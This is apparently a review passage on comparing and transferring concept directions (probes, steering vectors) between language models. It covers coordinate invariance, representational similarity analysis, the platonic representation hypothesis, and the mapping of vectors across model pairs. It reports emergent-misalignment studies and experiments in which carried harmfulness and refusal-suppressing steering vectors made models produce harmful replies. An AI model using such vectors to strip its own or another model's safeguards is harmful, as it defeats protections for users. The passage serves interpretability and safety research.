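Researchers cannot compare two models' honesty directions entry by entry, because the activations may differ in width and each model's coordinates are arbitrary. They can instead compare relations between concepts within each model, such as whether honesty is closer to kindness or to bluntness. This works reasonably well, but it depends on an easily missed assumption about coordinates.

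### Which changes of coordinates leave a claim true

Rotating a space preserves the angles between vectors, but many other changes of coordinates don't. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, −2) are perpendicular, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every vector, as when converting one measurement from yards to feet, they become (6, 1) and (3, −2). The cosine of the angle between them is now 16 / (√37 × √13), or about 0.73, even though the new coordinates contain the same information as the old ones.

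In the residual stream, most current models could not compensate exactly for this change, because their layers first divide an activation by its overall length. Attention allows many more such changes. Each token has a query and a key, and the product of one token's query and another's key determines how much information moves between them. The query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) give 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If we triple the first entry of every query and divide the first entry of every key by 3, we get (3, 2) and (1, 1), and the product is still 5. The model behaves exactly as before, but the angles between its keys have changed. Many models also rotate queries and keys to mark the positions of words, which limits these changes but does not rule them out. Yao and colleagues conclude that the cosine between two keys is not a property of what the model computes.

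They propose that any claim about representations should state which changes of coordinates would leave it true. The main options, each of which also allows shifting the origin, are these:

| Changes allowed | What survives them |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | Whether a direction lies in a given plane |
| Rotations and uniform scaling | Cosines between directions, and which items are nearest neighbours |
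| Rotations only | Distances, lengths and steering strengths |

A claim is stronger if it holds under more changes, but allowing too many changes can make it trivial. Suppose that two models each have 1,000 concept directions in 4,096 dimensions, and that no direction is a combination of the others in its model. Some invertible matrix then maps every direction in one model exactly onto the direction with the same name in the other. Such a matrix would exist even if someone had shuffled the names, so the claim that the directions are "the same up to an invertible matrix" is trivial here. Yao and colleagues cite a similar result for activations, which applies whenever the activations have at least as many entries as there are texts.

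The type of vector also matters. If (1, −2) is a probe, it has to become (1/3, −2) after the tripling to give the same scores as before. Its score for (6, 1) is then 2 − 2 = 0, the same as its original score for (2, 1). With the probe adjusted in this way, a zero score stays zero under any invertible change, but two steering vectors at a right angle may not stay at one.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about its particular weights, but point out that anyone who attributes those angles to more than one training run has to show that they are stable across runs. Comparing cosines between unrelated models also assumes that the models differ by little more than rotation and uniform scaling.

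### Models fine-tuned from one ancestor

Comparison is easier when two models were fine-tuned from the same base model. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes, so both models keep roughly the same coordinates, and their directions can be meaningfully compared by cosine similarity without first mapping one model's activation space to the other's.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment. A well-behaved model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as 6,000 examples of insecure code, begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues also suppressed misaligned behaviour across models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a related overlap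 between insecure code and toxic text, although the leading direction for toxic text matched the second direction for code, not the first.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured a cosine of 0.90 between directions from fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, against an empirical baseline of 0.11. Random directions in 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.014, so using them as the baseline would have exaggerated the result. The empirical baseline is higher, presumably because directions computed from real activations tend to overlap somewhat whatever they represent.

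Sibling models probably agree because they inherited the direction from their common ancestor. Nadaf ran the ancestor, before any harmful fine-tuning, on the same response after two different prompts, one calling the speaker dangerously reckless and the other calling the speaker carefully cautious. Nadaf then extracted the four main directions of the activation differences in each of four unrelated subject areas. The sets from different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, where identical sets would score 1 and random ones 0.0008. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow harmful behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked that learning itself and not just its generalisation.

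Haseeb and Tahir found that models fine-tuned from the same base model also share components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. The chance that three random lists of five would share even one head is less than one in a thousand.

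They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those the same heads would have produced before fine-tuning. On nine test prompts, the share of misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for the medical model, from 51% to 13% for the financial one and from 42% to 11% for the sports one. Transplanting the outputs of the three shared heads from one sibling to another restored, on average, 59% to 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The transplant is possible because head 4 of layer 21 is the same component in every sibling, but this head has no counterpart in an unrelated model.

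The agreement is impressive, but because the three models are siblings, their results are closer to one independent observation than to three. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three directions from answers that the medical model had written, which makes agreement more likely.

### Turning relations into a table

For models without a common ancestor, researchers borrow a method from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. Neuroscientists can't match the cells of one brain with those of another either, so they compare which stimuli each brain treats as similar. The version for concept directions has four steps:

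1. Compute directions for the same concepts in both models, at the same relative depth, such as halfway through.
2. In each model, calculate the cosine between every pair of concepts and arrange the results in a square table.
3. Discard the diagonal, which compares each concept with itself, and one of the two mirror-image halves.
4. List the remaining cosines from both tables in the same order and correlate the two lists.

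For example, suppose that model A has two numbers per activation, with directions (1, 0) for warmth, (0.8, 0.6) for empathy and (0, 1) for order. Model B has three numbers per activation, and its directions for the same concepts are (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Nobody can compare (1, 0) with (0, 0, 1), but the tables are easy to compare:

| Pair | Cosine in A | Cosine in B |
|---|---|---|
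| Warmth and empathy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Warmth and order | 0 | 0 |
| Empathy and order | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, and the rank correlation is 1. If the columns were identical, some rotation would map A's directions, padded with zeros, exactly onto B's. A high correlation is a weaker result, because halving every cosine in B would leave it unchanged.

Two models may share a common structure even if their tables of cosines differ, because cosines can miss information that a fitted probe finds. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) tested how well 30 personas could be told apart using a model's activations. In a Llama model, a linear classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.97, while a cosine-based method reached only about 0.77. Restricting the cosines to ten dimensions chosen with the classifier's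 help raised the figure to 0.91. The pattern was the same in a Qwen and a Mistral model, but with lower scores.

### A thousand concepts in three models

The largest comparison of this kind uses Feature Stories. Scherbakov and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of its 1,036 concepts in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which gives 536,130 pairs per model. The cosines agreed strongly across models throughout the middle third of the layers.

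A high overall correlation could hide a few concepts whose neighbours differ between models, so the team also compared each concept's profile (its cosines with the other 1,035 concepts). The median correlation between a concept's profiles across models was 0.987, and nine in ten concepts had a correlation of at least 0.967. Procedural concepts had the lowest correlations, including "exact closed-form solution" (0.868) and "working backward from the goal" (0.896). Correlations for social dispositions such as "setting boundaries" and "active listening" were above 0.994.

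The team also looked for the few directions, which they call modes, that account for most of the variation among the concept vectors. They matched modes between models by comparing how strongly each of the 1,036 concepts aligned with them. The six leading modes appeared in the same order in all three models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99.

| Mode | Share of variation in Llama | Example of a contrast along it |
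|---|---|---|
| Valence (good or bad) | 22.8% | Earning trust or breaking it |
| Order and boundaries | 12.6% | Protocols or improvisation |
| Authenticity | 10.0% | Authenticity or inauthenticity |
| Self-expansion | 6.2% | Seeking influence or avoiding it |
| Epistemic humility | 5.8% | Admitting uncertainty or feigning certainty |
| Traditionalism | 3.7% | Following customs or breaking them |

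Some evidence from outside the stories supports the name "valence". The difference between activations on five-star and one-star Amazon reviews had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the average concept vector, which closely follows the leading mode.

These few modes largely determine the correlation between tables. Each mode contributes to the squared cosines in proportion to the square of its share of the variation, so a large mode contributes far more than several small ones. In Qwen, the variation is equivalent to 10.3 equally strong modes, so the squares of all the shares add up to 1 / 10.3, or about 0.097. The modes after the sixth hold about 36% of the variation, and none holds more than 2.5%, so their squares add up to at most 0.36 × 0.025 = 0.009. The first six modes therefore account for at least nine-tenths of the sum of squares.

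A correlation of 0.987 is thus mainly evidence that the models represent broad contrasts, such as good and bad, similarly. It is weaker evidence that they separate warmth from empathy in the same way, since those two directions differ only slightly, with a cosine of 0.94 in Qwen. The concepts in some smaller groups do stay close together across models. The 29 concepts concerned with cooperation and compromise had an average cosine of 0.76 in Qwen, 0.71 in Llama and 0.74 in Gemma, compared with about 0.07 for random groups.

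The words associated with each direction matched much less well across models. For the same concept in two models, the 20 output words that each vector most favoured overlapped by 2.8% on average, compared with 0.1% for different concepts. For "instant gratification", Qwen's vector favoured "hurry", while Gemma's favoured "cepat", Indonesian for "fast".

Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that for broad questions about which concepts lie near each other, one of these models can be used in place of the others without further checks. This conclusion seems fair for these three models and these stories, but the models are similar in size and design, and all three processed the same texts.

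### Could the stories alone produce the agreement?

If the stories about warmth and the stories about empathy both mention hugs, the two directions will be close in any system that tracks which words appear. Three models could then produce nearly the same table because the stories share words, regardless of what the models learned in training.

The team's controls for wording don't measure how much of the agreement between models comes from vocabulary. The tests with word statistics and masked words concern individual concepts, and the masking test used only Qwen.

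Researchers could test this directly, with little computation, by representing each story as word counts, computing the same mean differences, and building a fourth table of cosines. If that table correlated with Qwen's at 0.95, the agreement between Qwen and Llama would be much less impressive. An untrained model could provide a fifth table. The comparison of the three models reports neither baseline. Gangloff's study of mathematical concepts gives a reason to include the word-count baseline, because the closeness of related concepts no longer stood out after he removed the part that word statistics could explain.

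Another useful check would be to compute Qwen's directions from one generator's stories and Llama's from the other's. The two sets of directions would then come from the same concept definitions but different sentences.

If the agreement came from word statistics, it would still be real, and much of what models learn about warmth presumably comes from the words that appear near "warmth" in text. But it would show that three models preserve a pattern in their input, which is a much weaker finding than that they independently developed the same organisation of concepts.

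### Characters that each model plays itself

Having each model write its own text avoids the problem of identical stories. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including a bard, a ghost and a reviewer. Each model wrote 1,200 replies per role, and they averaged its activations over the replies that fitted the role to get a vector for each role. They then computed the principal components of each model's role vectors and compared across models how the roles aligned with those components.

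| Component | Correlation, Qwen and Llama | Correlation, Gemma and either |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | near 0 |

The first component runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The models' default assistant persona lies almost at the consultant end. Repeating the procedure with 240 traits gave a similar first component, with "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other.

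Agreement declines much faster than it did for the modes in Feature Stories. The different texts may be part of the reason, but comparing components can also exaggerate disagreement. If two components explain nearly the same amount of variation, a small disturbance can rotate them within the plane they span, so two models may share the plane even though their individual axes look unrelated.

The high correlation for the first component is good evidence that the models share something beyond identical sentences. But the models were given the same instructions, and any competent model will write more theatrically as a bard than as a consultant, so the shared axis could partly reflect that difference in style.

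Lu and colleagues also found nearly identical components in the base version of Gemma, before it was trained as a chat model, and they suggest that the axes come from pretraining. However, they ran the base model on replies generated by the chat model. A match was therefore more likely, both because the chat model was trained from the base model and because the two models processed the same text.

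### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024. Their platonic representation hypothesis is that networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. They proposed that these representations are converging on a common statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's theory that visible things are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

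To test the hypothesis, researchers show pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. They then use two kinds of measure:

- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares all the relations at once. In its linear form, researchers subtract each model's average activation, calculate the dot product between every pair of items, and take the cosine between the two resulting tables.
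- **Neighbour overlap** compares only the closest relations. For each item, researchers find its ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the share that the two lists have in common.

Both measures rose with the models' capability, which seemed to support the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the rise came from the models' sizes.

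One problem is width. Suppose that two models produce nothing but independent random numbers, with d entries for each of n items. The expected CKA is then approximately

d / (d + n)

Two unrelated models score above zero because the diagonal of each table holds each item's product with itself, which is always positive. With 4,096 entries per activation and 1,024 items, they would score about 0.8. Real activations vary mainly along fewer dimensions, so the effect is smaller in practice, but wider models still tend to score higher. Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem, because with ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the overlap expected by chance is 10 / 1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width.

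The other problem is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers often calculate the similarity for every pair and report the highest value. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, so their highest similarity by chance will usually exceed that of two 10-layer models, which have only 100 pairs.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture gets a random one, and repeating the whole analysis hundreds of times, including the search for the best layers. They find the score τ that the shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time and rescale the real score s:

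calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Most of the apparent global convergence had therefore come from width and depth, but the similarity in neighbours was not an artefact of either. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, according to which the representations of capable networks become similar in which items are near each other, but not in the distances between them.

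These corrections do not undermine the profile correlations in Feature Stories. A correlation that leaves out each concept's cosine with itself averages zero under random shuffling of the concept names, and Scherbakov and colleagues matched layers by depth without searching for the best pair. But calibration would not show whether the agreement comes from the wording of the shared stories. Shuffling breaks every connection between the two tables, including any that comes from wording, so agreement due to wording would still pass the test.

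### Near and far, or which and how much

According to Yao and colleagues, nobody can judge the platonic hypothesis without knowing which changes of coordinates it allows. But in their classification, CKA and neighbour overlap are invariant to the same changes, so a difference in invariance can't explain why the two measures gave different results.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Neighbour overlap is a local measure of which items are close, while CKA is a global measure that depends on how similar they are, so the comparison mixed two differences. To separate them, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure connects all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links the two models share.

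This overlap was significant for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with capability. The team then gave shared links and shared neighbours less weight when their relative distances differed between the two models. At a setting that more than halves the weight for a 10% difference, local scores fell to 39% of their original level and global scores to 35%. This weighting was bound to lower the scores somewhat, but their rise with capability also flattened as the penalty became stricter. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the exact distances between them.

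The evidence about distances is convincing, but the evidence for global convergence is less so. A minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are between an item and its nearest neighbour. That may be why the tree measure had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

### Untrained models can look more alike

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families and to versions of the same models with random weights. The untrained models agreed with one another more than the trained ones did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if convergence results from learning.

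| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap of five nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity to the models' shared architecture. The input probably contributes too, because two problems that share many words enter any of these networks as similar sets of vectors, and random layers tend to preserve that similarity.

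The CKA figures are uncalibrated, so width may have inflated them, but width can't explain the neighbour overlap, for which chance is below 1%. Neighbour overlap can therefore be far above chance before any training. For language models that are given the same texts, including the three in Feature Stories, the relevant baseline is an untrained model rather than a shuffled list. Pictures and captions are a better test in this respect, because a caption shares no pixels with its picture.

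The similarity of trained models also depended on depth. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Feature Stories compares the middle third of the layers while the models read, so the close agreement reported there may not extend to the later layers that shape an answer.

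Separately trained models can also develop similar representations when their training languages have no words in common. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built pairs of artificial languages whose grammars have the same upper levels but different vocabularies and lower-level rules, so that every sentence in one has a translation in the other. They trained one small transformer on each language. A sentence in one model and its translation in the other had similar neighbourhoods, most clearly in the middle layers, and the similarity was stronger when the languages shared more of their grammar. The theory attributes this similarity to the hidden structure that both models have to infer to predict the next word.

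Doshi and colleagues distinguish similarity, where the same concepts lie near each other in both models, from alignment, where concepts have the same coordinates in both models. We can check whether honesty lies near kindness in both Llama and Qwen without alignment, but using Llama's honesty probe on Qwen requires either shared coordinates or a translation between the two models' coordinates.

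## Carrying a direction from one model into another

To translate between two models' coordinates, researchers run both on the same texts and fit a matrix that predicts one model's activations from the other's. If the matrix also turns Llama's honesty direction into one that works in Qwen, the two models represent honesty in corresponding ways, at least for the use tested.

Carrying a direction from one model into another is useful mainly when the labels came from the first model's behaviour, such as lies it told unprompted, or when the aim is to measure how similar the models are. Otherwise, anyone who still has the contrast set has little need to do so, because they can run its texts through Qwen and compute Qwen's own direction in minutes.

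### Fitting the map

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer in each model, usually at a similar relative depth. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for the layer most closely related to it by a linear map.
2. Run both models on the same neutral texts, which should have nothing to do with the concept, and record the activations.
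3. Fit a matrix M and an offset b so that M h_A + b comes close to h_B, where h_A is the source model's activation and h_B is the target model's.
4. Carry the direction across.
5. Use it in the target model as a probe or for steering, and compare it with the target's own direction for the concept.

Models from different developers often split text into different tokens, so their activations don't pair up token by token. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this by using only the last token of each text. Within one model family, researchers can use every token, which gives them far more data. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between two sizes of Gemma-2 on ten million tokens.

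The simplest way to fit M is least squares, which minimises

Σ |M h_A + b − h_B|²

over the texts. If the source's activations have 4,096 entries, M needs 4,096 weights for each entry of the target's. With fewer texts than that, least squares can usually reproduce the target's activations on those texts exactly and still predict badly on others. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights to keep them small. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their ridge maps on 12,800 texts from Wikipedia and chose the strength of the penalty on another 3,200.

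A rotation-only map, or orthogonal Procrustes map, can turn or reflect the space but not stretch it. Researchers compute it by subtracting each model's average activation, summing the products h_B h_Aᵀ over all the texts, and factoring the sum by singular value decomposition into U S Vᵀ. The best rotation is U Vᵀ. If the two models have different widths, this map rotates a subspace that fits into both and discards the rest.

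Suppose two coordinates vary independently, and the target model's activations are the source model's with the first coordinate tripled. Least squares recovers the tripling and maps (2, 1) to (6, 1). The best rotation changes nothing, so (2, 1) stays 17 degrees away from the correct direction. But a rotation has less freedom to fit chance patterns in the data, and when it works, it supports the stronger claim that the two models arrange their activations at similar angles.

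### Why steering directions and probes follow different rules

A steering direction v is a change in an activation. When the source's activation moves from h to h + v, the predicted activation in the target moves by

(M(h + v) + b) − (M h + b) = M v

so v becomes M v, and the offset cancels. Bello and colleagues keep the offset and steer with M v + b. This adds the same b to the vector for every concept, so if b is long compared with M v, the vectors for dogs and for speaking French will come out nearly alike.

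A probe w turns an activation into a score, and its carried version should give the same text about the same score. In the target model we have h_B, so we first need to get back to the source's coordinates. This takes a reverse map, N h_B + c, which predicts the source's activations from the target's. The score is then

w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀ w) · h_B + w · c

so the probe becomes Nᵀ w, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The constant w · c raises every score equally, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

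The mean difference (2, 1) and the Fisher probe (0.5, 4) from the earlier example show the effect of using the wrong rule. The forward map triples the first coordinate, and the reverse map divides it by 3.

| Vector | In the source | In the target, right rule | In the target, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering direction | (2, 1) | (6, 1) | (0.67, 1) |
| Probe | (0.5, 4) | (0.17, 4) | (1.5, 4) |

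In the source model, steering by (2, 1) raises the probe's score by 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5. When both vectors are carried correctly, the increase in the target model is also 1/6 × 6 + 4 × 1 = 5. Sending the probe through the forward map instead gives 1.5 × 6 + 4 × 1 = 13. The probe performs worse despite this larger increase, because the wrong rule gives the noisy first coordinate nine times the weight it should have. With the noise levels of the earlier example, the AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.84.

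The two rules coincide for a rotation, because the transpose of its inverse is the rotation itself. They differ for other maps, and N isn't just the inverse of M. M has no inverse if the models differ in width. Even when the widths are equal, noise makes a regression in either direction predict values nearer the average. In one dimension, the product of the two slopes is the squared correlation rather than 1. Chen and colleagues therefore train both maps together and add a penalty when they fail to undo each other.

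### When the map has already seen the concept

One experiment seems to show almost perfect transfer. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (January 2025) carried steering vectors for eleven concepts, including harmfulness, sycophancy and fear, between the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Without steering, Llama-2 assigned answers that accept human correction an average probability of 63.8%. Its own vector raised this to 91.2%, and vectors from the other two models raised it to 91.4%.

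Much of this success was built in, because Huang and colleagues fitted each map by least squares on the contrast set for the same concept. If the map reproduces the target's activations on those texts exactly, it also reproduces their averages:

M(μ₊ − μ₋ in the source) = μ₊ − μ₋ in the target

The carried vector is then the target model's own steering vector. When a contrast set has fewer texts than each activation has entries, as many do, this would happen with almost any two models, even if they had little in common. For four of the concepts, including harmfulness, the vectors were principal components rather than averages, but the carried vector is still a combination of differences between the target's own activations.

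Huang and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they fitted the map on texts for a different concept. The table shows the share of harmful replies, with ranges covering the two possible source models.

| Target | No steering | Own vector | Map fitted on harmfulness | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 36–94% |
| Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 88–90% | 32–42% |
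| Llama-3.1 | 4% | 100% | 96–98% | 38–64% |

The carried vectors still work, but usually much less well. For the seven concepts with multiple-choice questions, they lowered the probability of the intended answer in only 4 of 42 cases. When the models wrote free-form answers, the average score for the concept fell below the unsteered score in 16 of 42 cases, though usually by little. Huang and colleagues report 17 failures in 216 cases, but their table contains only 108 comparisons, and in 22 of them the vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

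Huang and colleagues also carried a harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B. The vector made at most 54% of the small model's replies harmful, but over 85% of the larger model's once it was carried across. They interpret this as a weak model steering a strong one. But the map was fitted on the harmfulness texts, so it may have supplied what the small model's vector lacked.

Two of the controls left out the fitted map. Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 have activations of the same width, so one model's vector can be added to the other without translation. Adding the Llama-3.1 vector this way lowered Llama-2's probability of accepting correction from 63.8% to 56.0%. The other control used a random matrix, and most probabilities ended up near 50%, as if the model were choosing at random between two options. A vector could also have this effect just by being too long, so a random control should match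 the length of the real vector.

### Maps fitted on words

Two models with the same vocabulary can be matched without any texts, because each has an output vector for every token. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (March 2025), Lee, Weber and colleagues fitted a least-squares map between models on the output vectors of 100,000 tokens, then used it to carry steering vectors from the hidden layers. They carried vectors for seven behaviours between Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and toxicity vectors between sizes of GPT-2. In most cases, the carried vectors had effects similar to those of the target model's own vectors. A vector for short-sighted choices, carried from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion one, had "simpler" and "immediate" among its nearest words.

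Lee and colleagues explain that adding a word's output vector to the final activation makes the word more likely, and that much of what is added to the residual stream earlier remains at the end. But an output vector scores activations, so by the rules above its coordinates change the way a probe's do. A map fitted on output vectors therefore suits probes better than steering directions, and it should carry steering directions well only if the two models differ by little more than a rotation and a change of scale.

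Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested rotations on 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. In a chosen layer of each model, they computed every word's "J-lens vector", the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word immediately or later in the text. For each pair, they fitted one rotation on the vectors for 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors for 300 other words from one model into the other.

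Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow therefore compared how the carried vector and the target's own vector changed the predictions for 2,499 other words. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of changes.

| Map | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression on J-lens vectors | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation on J-lens vectors | 0.78 | 0.72 |
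| Unrestricted linear map on output vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on mismatched words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation achieved 92% of ridge regression's correlation. Letting the map also rescale the space using each model's own covariance closed most of the gap (0.84 and 0.77), so ridge regression gains mainly by stretching the space. The output-vector map did much worse in earlier layers, reaching only 0.44 to 0.48 at 20% to 33% of the depth, while the rotation reached 0.85 to 0.86. This is a reason to be careful about using output vectors as a shortcut, at least for directions from early layers.

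The 92% compares the two maps with each other, not with the target model's own vector. Murphy and Brostow also carried vectors between language models and image classifiers that had never processed text. In those transfers, the rotation had 84–85% of the effect of ridge regression but only 20–23% of the effect of the target model's own vectors.

Transfer to a model trained on both images and text worked far better. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B's vector for "elephant" minus its vector for "dog" was rotated into Qwen3-VL-2B and added to the left half of an image showing two dogs. The model's output then described an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, the output placed the new object only in the correct half in 92% of tests. The rate was 100% with the model's own vectors and 0% with a rotation fitted on mismatched words.

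Nobody has explained why a rotation comes so close. Most of these models divide activations by their length before using them, which fixes the angles within each model but doesn't explain why two separately trained models would share them. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the models learn the same relations among concepts, as the platonic representation hypothesis predicts, but they call this a conjecture and do not test it.

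### From small models to larger ones

If directions carried over reliably from small models to large ones, researchers could do compute-heavy exploratory work on the small ones. In June 2025, Bello and colleagues carried steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. A vector that stopped the smaller model from refusing harmful requests did the same in the larger one, about as well as the larger model's own vector. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one also worked. Each point on their curves averages only 15 replies, so small differences would not show.

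They also used a set of multiple-choice tasks. For each question, they measured how much Gemma-2-9B preferred the intended answer, once with its own vector and once with the carried one. The two sets of preferences correlated strongly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sets come from the same model answering the same questions and would correlate perfectly even if neither vector had any effect. Comparing how much each vector changed the unsteered preferences would avoid this problem.

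Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a non-linear network instead.

Chen and colleagues tested their maps with model stitching, which means starting to process a text in one model and finishing in another. Switching from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium halfway through gave a prediction error 11% higher than GPT-2 medium's and about the same as GPT-2 small's. Switching from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B raised the error by 39%, making the combination worse than either model alone.

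Probes still transferred well between two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. On average across eight classification datasets, a probe from Pythia-70M was about as accurate in Pythia-160M as Pythia-160M's own probe. Chen and colleagues tested steering on the Gemma pair, using vectors that make a model reply in another language. The table gives the share of Gemma-2-9B's replies that were in the intended language for six of the 20 languages.

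| Language | Own vector | Vector carried from Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Over all 20 languages, the averages are 32% for the model's own vectors and 22% for the carried ones, but for individual languages, transfer tends either to work well or to fail almost completely. Greek shows that the map can cause the failure. Each model's own Greek vector worked well (85% in the smaller model), but the vector was almost useless after the transfer. Languages that were more common in a sample of OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to fit the map, tended to transfer better. A map fitted on little Greek text probably contains little information about where the Greek vector belongs in the other model.

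For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the carried vector worked far better than Gemma-2-9B's own. The target model's own vector is therefore not an upper limit on how well a carried vector can work, and a transfer can score well because the vector it is compared with is poor.

### Do probes or steering directions transfer better?

None of these experiments shows whether detection or steering transfers better, because none carried both kinds of direction between the same two models for the same concept. Sadeghi and Becker did this for truthfulness and sentiment, using the same Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as in their single-model experiments. They used the probe rule to carry the best probe and the steering rule to carry the mean difference. For steering, they again held the side effect on neutral text constant.

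The table shows how much of the target model's own performance each carried direction kept. For probes, this is the share of the AUROC above 0.5. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, a carried probe that keeps 85% would have an AUROC of about 0.89.

| Source and target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
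| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes carried into another model kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC, and mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect. The probe kept a larger share in 11 of the 12 cases. The pattern was the same for "unknown" directions, which make a model produce "I don't know" answers: 89–96% of the above-chance AUROC and 30–79% of the steering effect remained.

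The results are less decisive under the rule Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, which counted a share of at least 80% as strong transfer and a share below 50% as weak. Most of the steering results fell between the two thresholds, which left nine of the twelve cases inconclusive. Only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma met the criteria for a probe that transfers and a steering direction that doesn't. In two sentiment cases, from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen, both the probe and the steering direction transferred strongly.

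The two percentages also measure different things. AUROC has a ceiling, so a probe that loses a third of the separation between the groups can still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. The carried probes kept 65–79% of the separation, measured in standard deviations. This was more than the percentage kept for steering in nine of the twelve cases, including all six for truthfulness. The twelve cases involve only three models, so they are not independent.

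Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, as it probably did for Greek. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in activations on new neutral texts but only 13–47% on the concept texts, with the lowest figures for truthfulness. A map fitted on a wider range of texts might narrow the gap between probes and steering directions.

How well steering transfers also depends on which steering direction is used. After the transfer, a sentiment direction between the probe and the mean difference (λ = 10τ) had 79–120% of the effect of the target's own mean difference, and it beat the carried mean difference in all six cases. For truthfulness, the in-between direction beat the carried mean difference in only two of six. The result is good evidence that probes transfer better than mean differences, but weaker evidence for the general claim that models are more alike in which directions detect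 a concept than in which directions steer it.

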